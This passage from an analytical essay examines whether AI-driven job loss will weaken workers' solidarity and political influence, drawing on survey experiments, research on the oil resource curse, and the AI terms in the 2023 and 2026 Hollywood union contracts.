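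The publicity campaigns are closer to the AI debate. According to Park and Tegmark, the packaging industry and associated companies such as Coca-Cola created Keep America Beautiful, whose famous adverts against littering made waste look like a matter of individual behaviour. Plastics companies later promoted recycling through the Council for Solid Waste Solutions, although scientists had warned executives in 1973 that recycling plastic was costly and sorting it "infeasible". Less than 10% of plastic is successfully recycled.

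Park and Tegmark argue that these campaigns split environmentalists into those who wanted to clean up immediately and those who thought cleaning up distracted from using less packaging. That is plausible, but they don't show how many people stopped pushing for limits on packaging because of the campaigns. Also, the environmentalists disagreed about remedies, whereas the argument about AI depends on a split between people who have already lost work and people who haven't.

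### What AI leaders say

Park and Tegmark sort AI leaders' remarks by the five traits that make people wait. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that "worrying about AI today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", which could make listeners complacent. The AI researcher Rich Sutton called succession to AI inevitable, which could make them defeatist. Park and Tegmark acknowledge that the quotations don't prove that anyone intended to divide the opposition. The quotations also don't show that any listener changed their mind.

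A bigger problem is that almost any remark by a leader would fit the theory, which treats playing down the danger as encouraging complacency and stressing it as encouraging defeatism. Sam Altman's quip that AI would probably end the world but produce great companies in the meantime is listed under defeatism, though it might just as well alarm people into action. The only remark that would count against the theory is one saying both that the threat is serious and that the public can still do something about it.

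Some have since come close. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that companies and governments should stop sugar-coating this. OpenAI's leaders now propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Neither statement sounds complacent. But when someone who is still building the technology warns about it, people may also conclude that nobody can stop it. In the model, warnings can either unite people or make them give up, and we can't tell from these statements which effect is larger.

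### Do warnings make people act?

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this question, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three versions of a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, and a control group read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and support for the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

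Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
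| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (no clear effect) |

The paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential. This holds for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one, which most resembles a campaign against replacing people. The pessimistic statement's estimated effect is 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so a pessimistic message could make slightly more people willing to sign, but probably not many more.

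People's stated intentions were also a poor guide to their actions. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The survey's design may explain part of the gap, since the link to the petition came only at the end. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only effects on intentions. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

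The effects on policy views did not last either. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, people's views no longer differed according to which statement they had read. A single short text is a weak treatment, and an American election and the fall of the German government had happened in between. A real campaign would repeat its message, so its effects might last longer.

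In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) found that, among 37,079 people surveyed in 38 European countries, those who thought AI replaced more work than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. To test for cause and effect, the researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace labour reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments, than those who read that it would create jobs.

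The experiments compared two messages with each other, so the gap could arise because bad news discourages people, good news encourages them, or both. The petition study measured something different, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. In that study, people who had read the pessimistic statement were almost 4 points more willing to sign than those who had read the optimistic one. Someone who thinks AI will destroy jobs might sign a petition in a survey and still see no point in joining a long public debate about technology.

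Park and Tegmark want people whose jobs are still safe to feel "accurate panic". If the British and American results hold up, panic alone could backfire. In a University of Vienna summary of the research, Granulo suggests stressing that AI's effect on work is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. This is similar to Park and Tegmark's other prediction that people unite more readily when they expect to succeed. But the experiments compared AI that replaces jobs with AI that creates them, so they did not test Granulo's message.

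### Other people's jobs and one's own

The model predicts that people who still have work will help those who have lost it once they realise that they are in danger too. A general warning may not make them realise this. In the petition study, people who read the pessimistic or balanced statement mentioned job losses more often, but none of the statements made people think their own job was less secure.

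An earlier US experiment points the same way. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022), 2,977 Americans read about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its staff. Only some versions of the article explained that machines would do the work instead. People who read those versions were slightly more pessimistic than other readers about technology's effect on American jobs, by 0.083 standard deviations. They were only 0.031 standard deviations more pessimistic about its effect on their own job, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both effects are tiny, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

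Knowing that machines were the cause did not increase support for retraining, financial help or regulation. It did increase the share of people who said that firms are justified in replacing workers with machines that do better work at lower cost, by 4.2 percentage points from 35.7%. This counts against the theory that people withhold support because they don't see the danger. Some may see it and still think employers have the right to replace workers.

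Ladreit also found signs that displaced workers blame the wrong cause. Among people who read about layoffs with no stated reason, those who said they had once lost a job to a robot supported restricting immigration more than the others did, by 0.42 standard deviations. Among people who read that machines caused the layoffs, the gap was 0.16. If this is right, accurate information could remove one source of division between native and immigrant workers. But the difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated.

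Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people feel safe because they think AI is a long way off. They showed 2,440 US adults forecasts that put the arrival of transformative AI at dates between 2026 and 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not change their views on when job losses would come or their support for retraining or a universal basic income. *AI labor politics* cites these results among several studies that found no "rage against the machine" over either robots or AI.

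Information seems to affect people's policy views more when it concerns their own work. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig, who showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The video affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not their support for ordinary redistribution.

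The best evidence for the model's prediction comes from Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*. They asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years, and the average answer was about 35%. Half of the workers then saw the average answer that people in similar jobs had given in an earlier survey. Those whose own guess was lower than that figure became more likely to say they would join a union, and wanted higher taxes and more generous benefits. Where the gap was 50 points or more, the average tax rate they preferred rose by 4 points.

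Joining a union costs money and involves acting with others, so joining one is closer to solidarity than signing a petition is. But the workers were responding to a threat to their own jobs, and a union might protect them without doing anything for people in other trades. The same bad news made them less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election. They seem to have become more willing to organise at work while losing faith in national politics. The Meta employees who petitioned against software that recorded their work seem to be a similar case.

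### Who feels threatened

Many people do not see AI as a threat to workers. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and sorted them by how they thought AI would affect firms, customers and workers. The largest group, 37.5%, thought it would replace workers' skills and lead to lower pay, less hiring and worse products. Another 33.5% thought it would make workers better at their jobs. The remaining 29% expected little change or didn't know.

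The first two groups also want different policies. People who expect AI to replace workers are more likely to favour taxing and regulating it and reducing immigration, while those who expect it to help workers prefer education and retraining. So even if everyone agreed that the government should act, a campaign would struggle to find a demand that suited them all. Calling for less immigration might also drive away immigrant workers, whose jobs are equally at risk.

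People whose jobs are most exposed to AI are not necessarily the most worried about it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers Western Europe, says highly exposed workers tend to expect better pay and job prospects, and argues that this weakens support for redistribution. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, found that workers who don't use AI are 18 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their career. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* also reports that workers earning under $50,000 a year are 8 to 9 points more likely than others to be worried.

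Park and Tegmark would probably call many of the optimistic office workers naive. Some may be, because hiring of young people has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. But others use AI tools every day and may know better than a researcher what AI can't do in their job. An experienced programmer whose employer has stopped hiring beginners may be right to expect a raise.

Workers who do feel threatened may withdraw from politics rather than organise. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey, supported by Google DeepMind, of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most people valued their jobs for more than the pay, with little difference between white-collar and blue-collar workers. When these people expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, they became especially pessimistic about politics and more inclined to call the system "rigged". This anger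 could lead them to join a movement or to stay away from one.

Jacobs also asked how large a guaranteed income people would need to give up their job. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their work would accept less. The amount fell by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. He can't tell whether fear of automation lowers people's demands or whether pessimists both expect automation and ask for less. If fear lowers their demands, warnings about automation could weaken workers' bargaining position even as they give workers a reason to organise.

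### Present and future harms

Park and Tegmark also blame disunity on infighting between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its future ones. The quarrel became prominent in 2023. In March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and critics replied that it ignored actual harms. Tegmark has a stake in this dispute because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. In May, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

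Soon afterwards an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who found such fears closer to religion than research. Some critics added that talk of doomsday suits technology companies. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

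Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about existential risk from AI reduces concern about its immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained among their main worries.

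One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a change of +0.11, indistinguishable from zero, so the earlier drop was probably chance.

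This is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about both. But campaigners and governments have limited money and time, and a parliamentary committee cannot spend the same hour on extinction and on illustrators' contracts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The results also address only the fear that doomsday talk distracts people from present harms. Park and Tegmark have the reverse worry, that talk of present harms makes people neglect future ones. They quote Mark Zuckerberg saying that AI companies will have to deal with existing misuse whether or not there is an existential crisis later.

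The dispute also doesn't match the division in the model. A professor who studies biased algorithms and one who studies human extinction may disagree fiercely while both have secure jobs. If they settled their dispute, an accountant might still see no reason to help a copywriter. Job loss is both a present and a future harm, so it may be one of the easier issues for the two camps to work on together.

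### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have directly tested the model's central claim by measuring whether people who still have work will make sacrifices for those who have lost theirs, and whether learning about their own risk changes this. Opinions about regulation don't test this directly because people give up nothing by stating them, and neither does joining a union, because it mainly protects the person who joins.

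Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give office workers €20 each and let them donate any of it to a campaign on behalf of illustrators. Half the workers, chosen at random, would first see AI do a core task from their own job. If the model is right, they should give more than the other half.

The researchers could also vary the campaign's goal, telling some participants that it seeks compensation for illustrators who have already lost commissions and others that it seeks a law protecting every occupation. If people act out of self-interest, as the model assumes, their own risk should affect their donations only when the campaign is for the law, which might protect them too. If their own risk also led them to give more towards compensation, sympathy would be part of the reason. If 30% of people normally donated, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of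 the four groups, or 5,600 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 35%. Battiston and colleagues surveyed about twice that many.

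## Whether losing economic leverage means losing political influence

A translator who loses all her clients can still vote. If elections decide what governments do, people could lose their bargaining power at work and still vote for an income, public services or limits on AI. The fifth link in the disempowerment argument holds only if governments listen to people partly because they need more from them than votes. Two works from 2025 argue that this is the case.

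### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) starts from the claim that people influence institutions in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and without trying because institutions can't run without them. For example, a government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep people healthy and educated, and a general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey.

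Kulveit and colleagues then argue that AI could weaken both kinds of influence by giving institutions an alternative to people. The table gives some examples.

| Institution | What it needs from people now | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Work and custom | AI workers, and sales to other companies and governments |
| Governments | Taxes, officials, police and soldiers | Taxes on AI companies, automated administration, surveillance and weapons |
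| Culture | People who write, perform and persuade | AI-made news, entertainment and companions |

They also claim that losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. A company that has replaced its staff with AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that suit it. Weaker laws let it replace more people, and AI-made media may persuade the public that this is normal. Any country that insisted on keeping people involved might fall behind those that didn't.

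Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could become permanent and might lead to human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and could lose the means to secure them. This could happen without any AI rebelling. They think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

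*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that governments may lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work has no economic value, but finds little reason to think that everyone would lose power. If AI systems do as they are told, the people who run the leading states and AI companies should stay in charge, and power would pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. That is a serious objection to the claim about extinction, but a translator whose work has lost its economic value would lose her influence in either case.

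Other papers make more cautious claims. *The Turing Trap* (2022) warns that concentrated economic power "often" leads to concentrated political power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do great damage. A reader can take the fifth link seriously without believing that it will probably hold.

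### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare income from AI with income from oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that wants more tax revenue builds schools, and a company that needs programmers offers them high pay and free meals.

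A government with enough oil can neglect its schools, because it needs only a few people to get the oil to port and has little financial reason to invest in the rest. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it won't run out and could also replace soldiers and civil servants. A common objection is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want them even as the government loses its incentive to pay for schools.

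This argument is incomplete for democracies, because a government that no longer profits from educated citizens may still lose the next election if it closes their schools. The curse would take hold there only if the second reason failed as well. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that people without money struggle to make demands, and that a state with advanced AI could spot almost any serious threat to its power early. These points are more convincing about revolts than about elections. Drago and Laine themselves expect autocracies to succumb to the curse and think democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

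### What oil has done to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross analysed data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He also found some support for three explanations. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which weakens demands for a say in government. They can also pay for larger security forces. Oil-based growth may not bring the social changes, such as better education and more specialised jobs, that tend to produce democracy.

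Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. That fits the idea that people have more influence where rulers need their work, since mines employ few people relative to their income and farms employ many. But Ross also notes that mineral income mostly reaches the state, while farm income usually goes to private producers. We can't tell from this pattern which difference matters more.

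In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding that oil tends to prevent democracy. Because countries with oil might be undemocratic for other reasons, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data back to 1800. They found no such general tendency. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

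Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as those without it. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often, or five times as often under a stricter definition of an oil producer. The 53 resource-reliant countries had become slightly more democratic, but Haber and Menaldo had not compared them with other countries, which had democratised much more.

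Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, those countries' governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, which gave rulers an income that did not depend on taxpayers.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) points out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico democratised while major oil producers. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds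 of studies and defended a fairly narrow claim about politics, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. I think the evidence since 1980 supports that claim, except in Latin America.

This research supports the intelligence curse less well. Most of the studies are about dictators, and a dictator who survives thanks to oil is a different case from an established democracy that stops listening to its voters. Oil also seems to have protected rulers only once they controlled the income, whereas AI income now goes mostly to private companies. As long as that continues, people in democracies have more to fear from companies' influence over governments than from governments that no longer need taxpayers. The comparison with oil is limited here too, because the oil companies of the 1950s were mostly foreign to the countries where they drilled, while American AI companies can lobby their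 own government and fund candidates at home.

### Why Norway is different

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who credits the institutions Norway had before it found oil. The country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a press that scrutinised the government, so voters could insist on a share of the money. In 2025 Norway's oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

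Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited by Drago and Laine, similarly found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies, which already have elections and courts as AI spreads. Drago and Laine are less hopeful, because few countries are as well run as Norway and freedom worldwide had declined for 19 years in a row.

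Norway is an incomplete test, however, because oil brought in money without replacing the work of Norwegian teachers, nurses and engineers. The government still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and a strike could still stop the country. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when neither its employers nor its government needs most citizens' work.

### Did the power to strike win the vote?

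If people won political rights because others needed their work, they might struggle to defend those rights once nobody needs it. In Belgium, for example, workers won the vote by striking after parliament rejected votes for all men in April 1893. About 200,000 went on strike, and within about a week parliament gave every man over 25 at least one vote, though richer and better-educated men got up to three. But an even larger strike for equal votes failed in 1902.

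The best statistical evidence comes from *Who Revolts?* (2019), in which Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig compared mass opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely to bring democracy than those dominated by other groups, such as peasants. The result was more robust for industrial workers, as we would expect if the power to stop production mattered. But industrial workers also lived close together and had unions, which would have helped them organise even if employers could have managed without them.

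Other people won the vote without striking. Women in New Zealand gained it in 1893, after nearly 32,000 of them signed a petition. Politicians also extended the vote to gain an advantage over rivals. Ruth Berins Collier concluded in *Paths toward Democracy* (1999) that workers had played a smaller part in Europe's early reforms than many accounts suggest, and a larger part in the transitions to democracy of the late twentieth century. Economic leverage seems to have been one important way to win political rights, but not a necessary one.

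People have used their economic leverage to keep their political rights. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, the elected government fled. Unions called a general strike, many civil servants refused to carry out the plotters' orders, and the coup collapsed within days. If software had run the ministries and the power stations, the plotters would have needed far less cooperation from workers and officials.

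Weapons have also changed how many people a ruler needs. *The Intelligence Curse* summarises work by MacInnes and colleagues on the ancient world. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power then became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse this by letting a few people control an effective army.

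### Votes, pensions and shares

The simplest objection to the fifth link is that people who lose their jobs can still vote. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect people to keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or tax companies run by AI and redistribute the money. Mass displacement might even increase displaced workers' political influence, since they would form a larger bloc of voters who want support. American factory workers lost millions of jobs after 2000, yet both parties courted them because many lived in states that decided presidential elections.

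Rich democracies also have a very good record of survival. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer per person than Argentina had been in 1975. However, as Ross notes, they left the oil-rich states of the Middle East out of their data. The rich countries they included had mostly become rich through their people's work, so we can't tell whether wealth or the need for workers protected democracy. The finding therefore may not hold for countries that AI makes rich.

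Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep their influence without working. Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the US public pension, helped make older Americans the country's most politically active age group by giving them an income, time and a benefit to defend. By this account, a government payment can give people political power even if they don't have a job.

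But working people pay for those pensions and expect to receive one themselves, so a politician who cuts pensions also angers people whose work the country needs. In the United States, fewer than three workers pay into Social Security for each person who draws from it. A benefit for displaced workers would have similar allies as long as most people had jobs and feared losing them. If most people had already lost their jobs, they would have more votes than today's pensioners, but they could no longer threaten to stop work or withhold much tax.

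People could also replace their wages with income from shares in AI companies, but few now own enough shares to do that. The poorer half of American households hold only about 1% of the country's shares, according to Federal Reserve estimates. Even Norway's sovereign wealth fund would pay each citizen only about $9,000 a year if it distributed 3% of its value. Much higher returns from AI would help, and governments could spread ownership more widely. But shares don't necessarily bring control. Alphabet and Meta, for example, have share classes that leave most votes with their founders. Owners also depend on courts and police to protect their property, so ownership can't fully replace political influence.

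One reply to all three objections is that people won these protections, and still enforce them, in societies that need their work. That is a good reason not to rely on past experience, but it is weaker evidence that people will lose the protections when their work is no longer needed. Almost every right we have comes from such a society, including some that people won without a strike, so this shared origin can't show whether rights depend on that need. Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. For example, officials obey election results partly out of habit and belief, and partly because they expect other officials to obey.

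### Would supporting everyone be cheap?

Suppose a country produces 100 units of output per person, half the population has no work, and the government gives each person without work 30 units. This costs 15% of output. If AI raises output to 400 units per person, the same support costs less than 4%. Even a fairly selfish elite might pay that to avoid trouble.

*The Intelligence Curse* accepts that abundance would reduce the harm, but argues that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. Outcomes in oil states can vary widely when the ruler is free to choose. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most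 of the money.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, explain such differences by whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. That suggests people without economic leverage can still get a lot from a government that fears them. Drago and Laine reply that the ruler can stop paying once the threat has passed, and that surveillance and drones could make revolts hopeless. In any case, better health care did not give Omanis the power to remove the sultan, so people can be comfortable and still lack political influence.

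*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which a monopoly sells AI. In the model, soon after companies start using it, a tax on the monopoly's profits raises too little to cover the losses of the workers AI replaces. The tax raises enough only when AI is much more productive, so the first people to lose work would need support from other taxpayers.

### If AI is not a monopoly

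The intelligence curse argument depends on AI income going to a few companies and the governments that tax them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubt that it will. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. AI looks like one because models are expensive to train and cheap to run, but Goldstein and Salib point out that rivals can catch up within about six months at a fraction of the cost. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, although critics said this figure left out the cost of earlier research. Companies also no longer depend much on data from their users to improve their models, so a large customer base is less of an advantage than in social media.

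Goldstein and Salib describe one possible 2045 in which the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year and four AI companies have automated about 6% of it. Each company has $10 trillion in revenue, but competition holds its profits to 1% of that, or $100 billion. Most of the benefit goes to customers, and wealth may be more equal than it is today.

In that world, governments could not fund themselves from AI companies' profits the way some do from oil. The four companies would together earn $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output. If governments took all of it and shared it equally, each person in the world would get less than $50 a year. This weakens the comparison with oil, but it also means voters could not pay for much support by taxing AI profits. They would have to tax the companies and people who gained from cheap AI, or scarce resources such as land and energy.

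Competition between AI companies would lower the price of AI, which would make workers cheaper to replace and would not make their work more necessary. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the gains may not reach ordinary people, for example if a chipmaker with little competition captures them. Their argument therefore answers fears about a few all-powerful AI companies better than it answers the claim that governments will stop needing citizens.

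### The 2026 elections

For now, American voters have some influence over AI. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and local voters sided against data centres in nearly all the ballot measures about them. Opponents of the data centres complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

The local votes show that people can have leverage that doesn't depend on their jobs. AI companies need land, water and electricity, and local voters can refuse to provide them. The towns also reached the same decision without having to form a single movement. But a company that one town rejects can try another, and a state or federal government could take the decision away from towns. Refusing a data centre may also keep local bills down without slowing job losses, since employers can use AI that runs elsewhere.

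The elections are weaker evidence about national policy. People choose a party for many reasons, so the Democrats' victory does not show what voters want done about AI. Groups funded by the AI industry and groups that favour stronger safety rules both campaigned. It is hard to say how much either side achieved, because such groups can choose to back candidates who would have won anyway. President Trump can also veto any AI law that the new Congress passes.

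This evidence doesn't show how much influence people would have after large-scale displacement, because almost everyone who voted in 2026 lived in an economy that still needed workers. AI can account for the loss of less than 1% of jobs in the ADP payroll sample. The US federal government also gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes. In rich countries, corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue on average in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, which suggests watching for the revenue mix to become more like an oil state's. The mix alone would not show that people had lost political influence, since Norway's oil revenue has not harmed its democracy, but a large shift would show that governments had become less dependent on people's work.

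A more informative test would be whether politicians start to ignore people who have lost their work. Researchers could compare districts where AI has displaced many people with similar districts where it has displaced few, and check how closely each representative's votes in parliament match local opinion before and after the displacement. If the match weakened only where many people had lost work, even though turnout had held up, that would be good evidence for the fifth link. If it did not weaken, the link would look less likely but would not be ruled out, because the displaced people would still live in a country whose government needs millions of other workers.

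## What unions and lawsuits have won

Hollywood's writers and actors bargained over AI in 2023 and again in 2026, so their contracts show how a well-organised workforce fared as the technology improved. In July 2023, with the writers on strike and the actors days away from joining them, the actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman said, "In three years, we won't have this kind of leverage." Mike Schur, who negotiated for the writers, thought studios might tell them "we don't need you" before the next talks in 2026, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023).

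The 2026 talks ended without a strike. Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) approved a contract on April 24, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA followed on June 4 and the Directors Guild on June 25. Whether this proves Bateman wrong depends on what the unions won and why they settled.

### The AI terms of 2023 and 2026

In 2023 screenwriters feared that studios would generate a first draft with AI and hire a person only to revise it, which pays much less than writing the original. Their contract removed that incentive by treating a writer who receives an AI-generated screenplay as its first writer, so the studio can't pay only a rewrite fee. Translators and illustrators who now revise machine output have no such rule.

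Actors worried mainly about digital replicas, computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA said the studios wanted to scan background actors for half a day's pay and use their likenesses forever without consent. The studios called this claim a deliberate distortion (Fortune, 2023). Under the final deal, a background actor called in only for scanning gets a full day's pay, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*.

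The table compares the main terms. The writers' terms come from WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence*. The actors' terms come mostly from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which reproduces parts of the union's summary.

| Issue | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written scripts | They don't reduce a writer's pay or credit, and studios must disclose them | Same |
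| Training AI on members' work | The WGA reserves the right to argue that this is prohibited | Studios must notify the writers' and actors' unions of certain training licences and discuss them on request |
| Consent to replicas | Required to create a replica and for most uses | Also covers replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan |
| Replicas that dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
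| Pay for replicas the studio didn't create | Open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum, plus any residuals (payments for reuse) |
| Replicas during a strike | No specific rule | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performers, who are not based on an identifiable actor | Notice and a chance to bargain | Studios also say they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" |

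The strike rule matters most for bargaining power, because a strike is a weaker threat if studios can keep filming with copies of the strikers. The consent requirement gives actors only limited protection. As SAG-AFTRA told members in *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2024), a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't be scanned. A star can turn the job down, but a background actor with no other offers may have little choice. Consent also protects only the person copied. If one actor lets replicas of her fill a crowd scene, the people who would otherwise have appeared in it have no say.

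The notice rule for training has large gaps. For actors, it applies only when a studio is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a commercially available AI system. A studio that trained a model for its own use would not have to notify the union under this rule. Even when the rule applies, the studio has to discuss payment but doesn't have to pay.

Directors won a training programme funded by employers and authority over AI-generated footage, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. These terms help directors who expect to work with AI, but they don't guarantee that studios will hire as many directors.

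### What the studios refused

The actors' union had been expected to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood. It would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay a union fund as much as a human would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the tax was a nonstarter because studios were not yet using such performers and did not want rules for a hypothetical case.

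Under the contract, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the performer adds significant value, even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. If they can't agree, the union can take the case to arbitration, where a neutral person decides it. Damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value".

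Suppose a role pays $20,000 and a synthetic performer costs $5,000. Under the Tilly Tax, the producer would have paid $25,000 and saved nothing by replacing the actor. Under the actual rule, the producer saves $15,000 unless the union wins in arbitration. If the producer sees a 30% chance of losing, damages would have to exceed $50,000 to outweigh the saving. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, and that delay could deter a producer with a tight schedule more than the damages would.

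### Was Bateman right about leverage?

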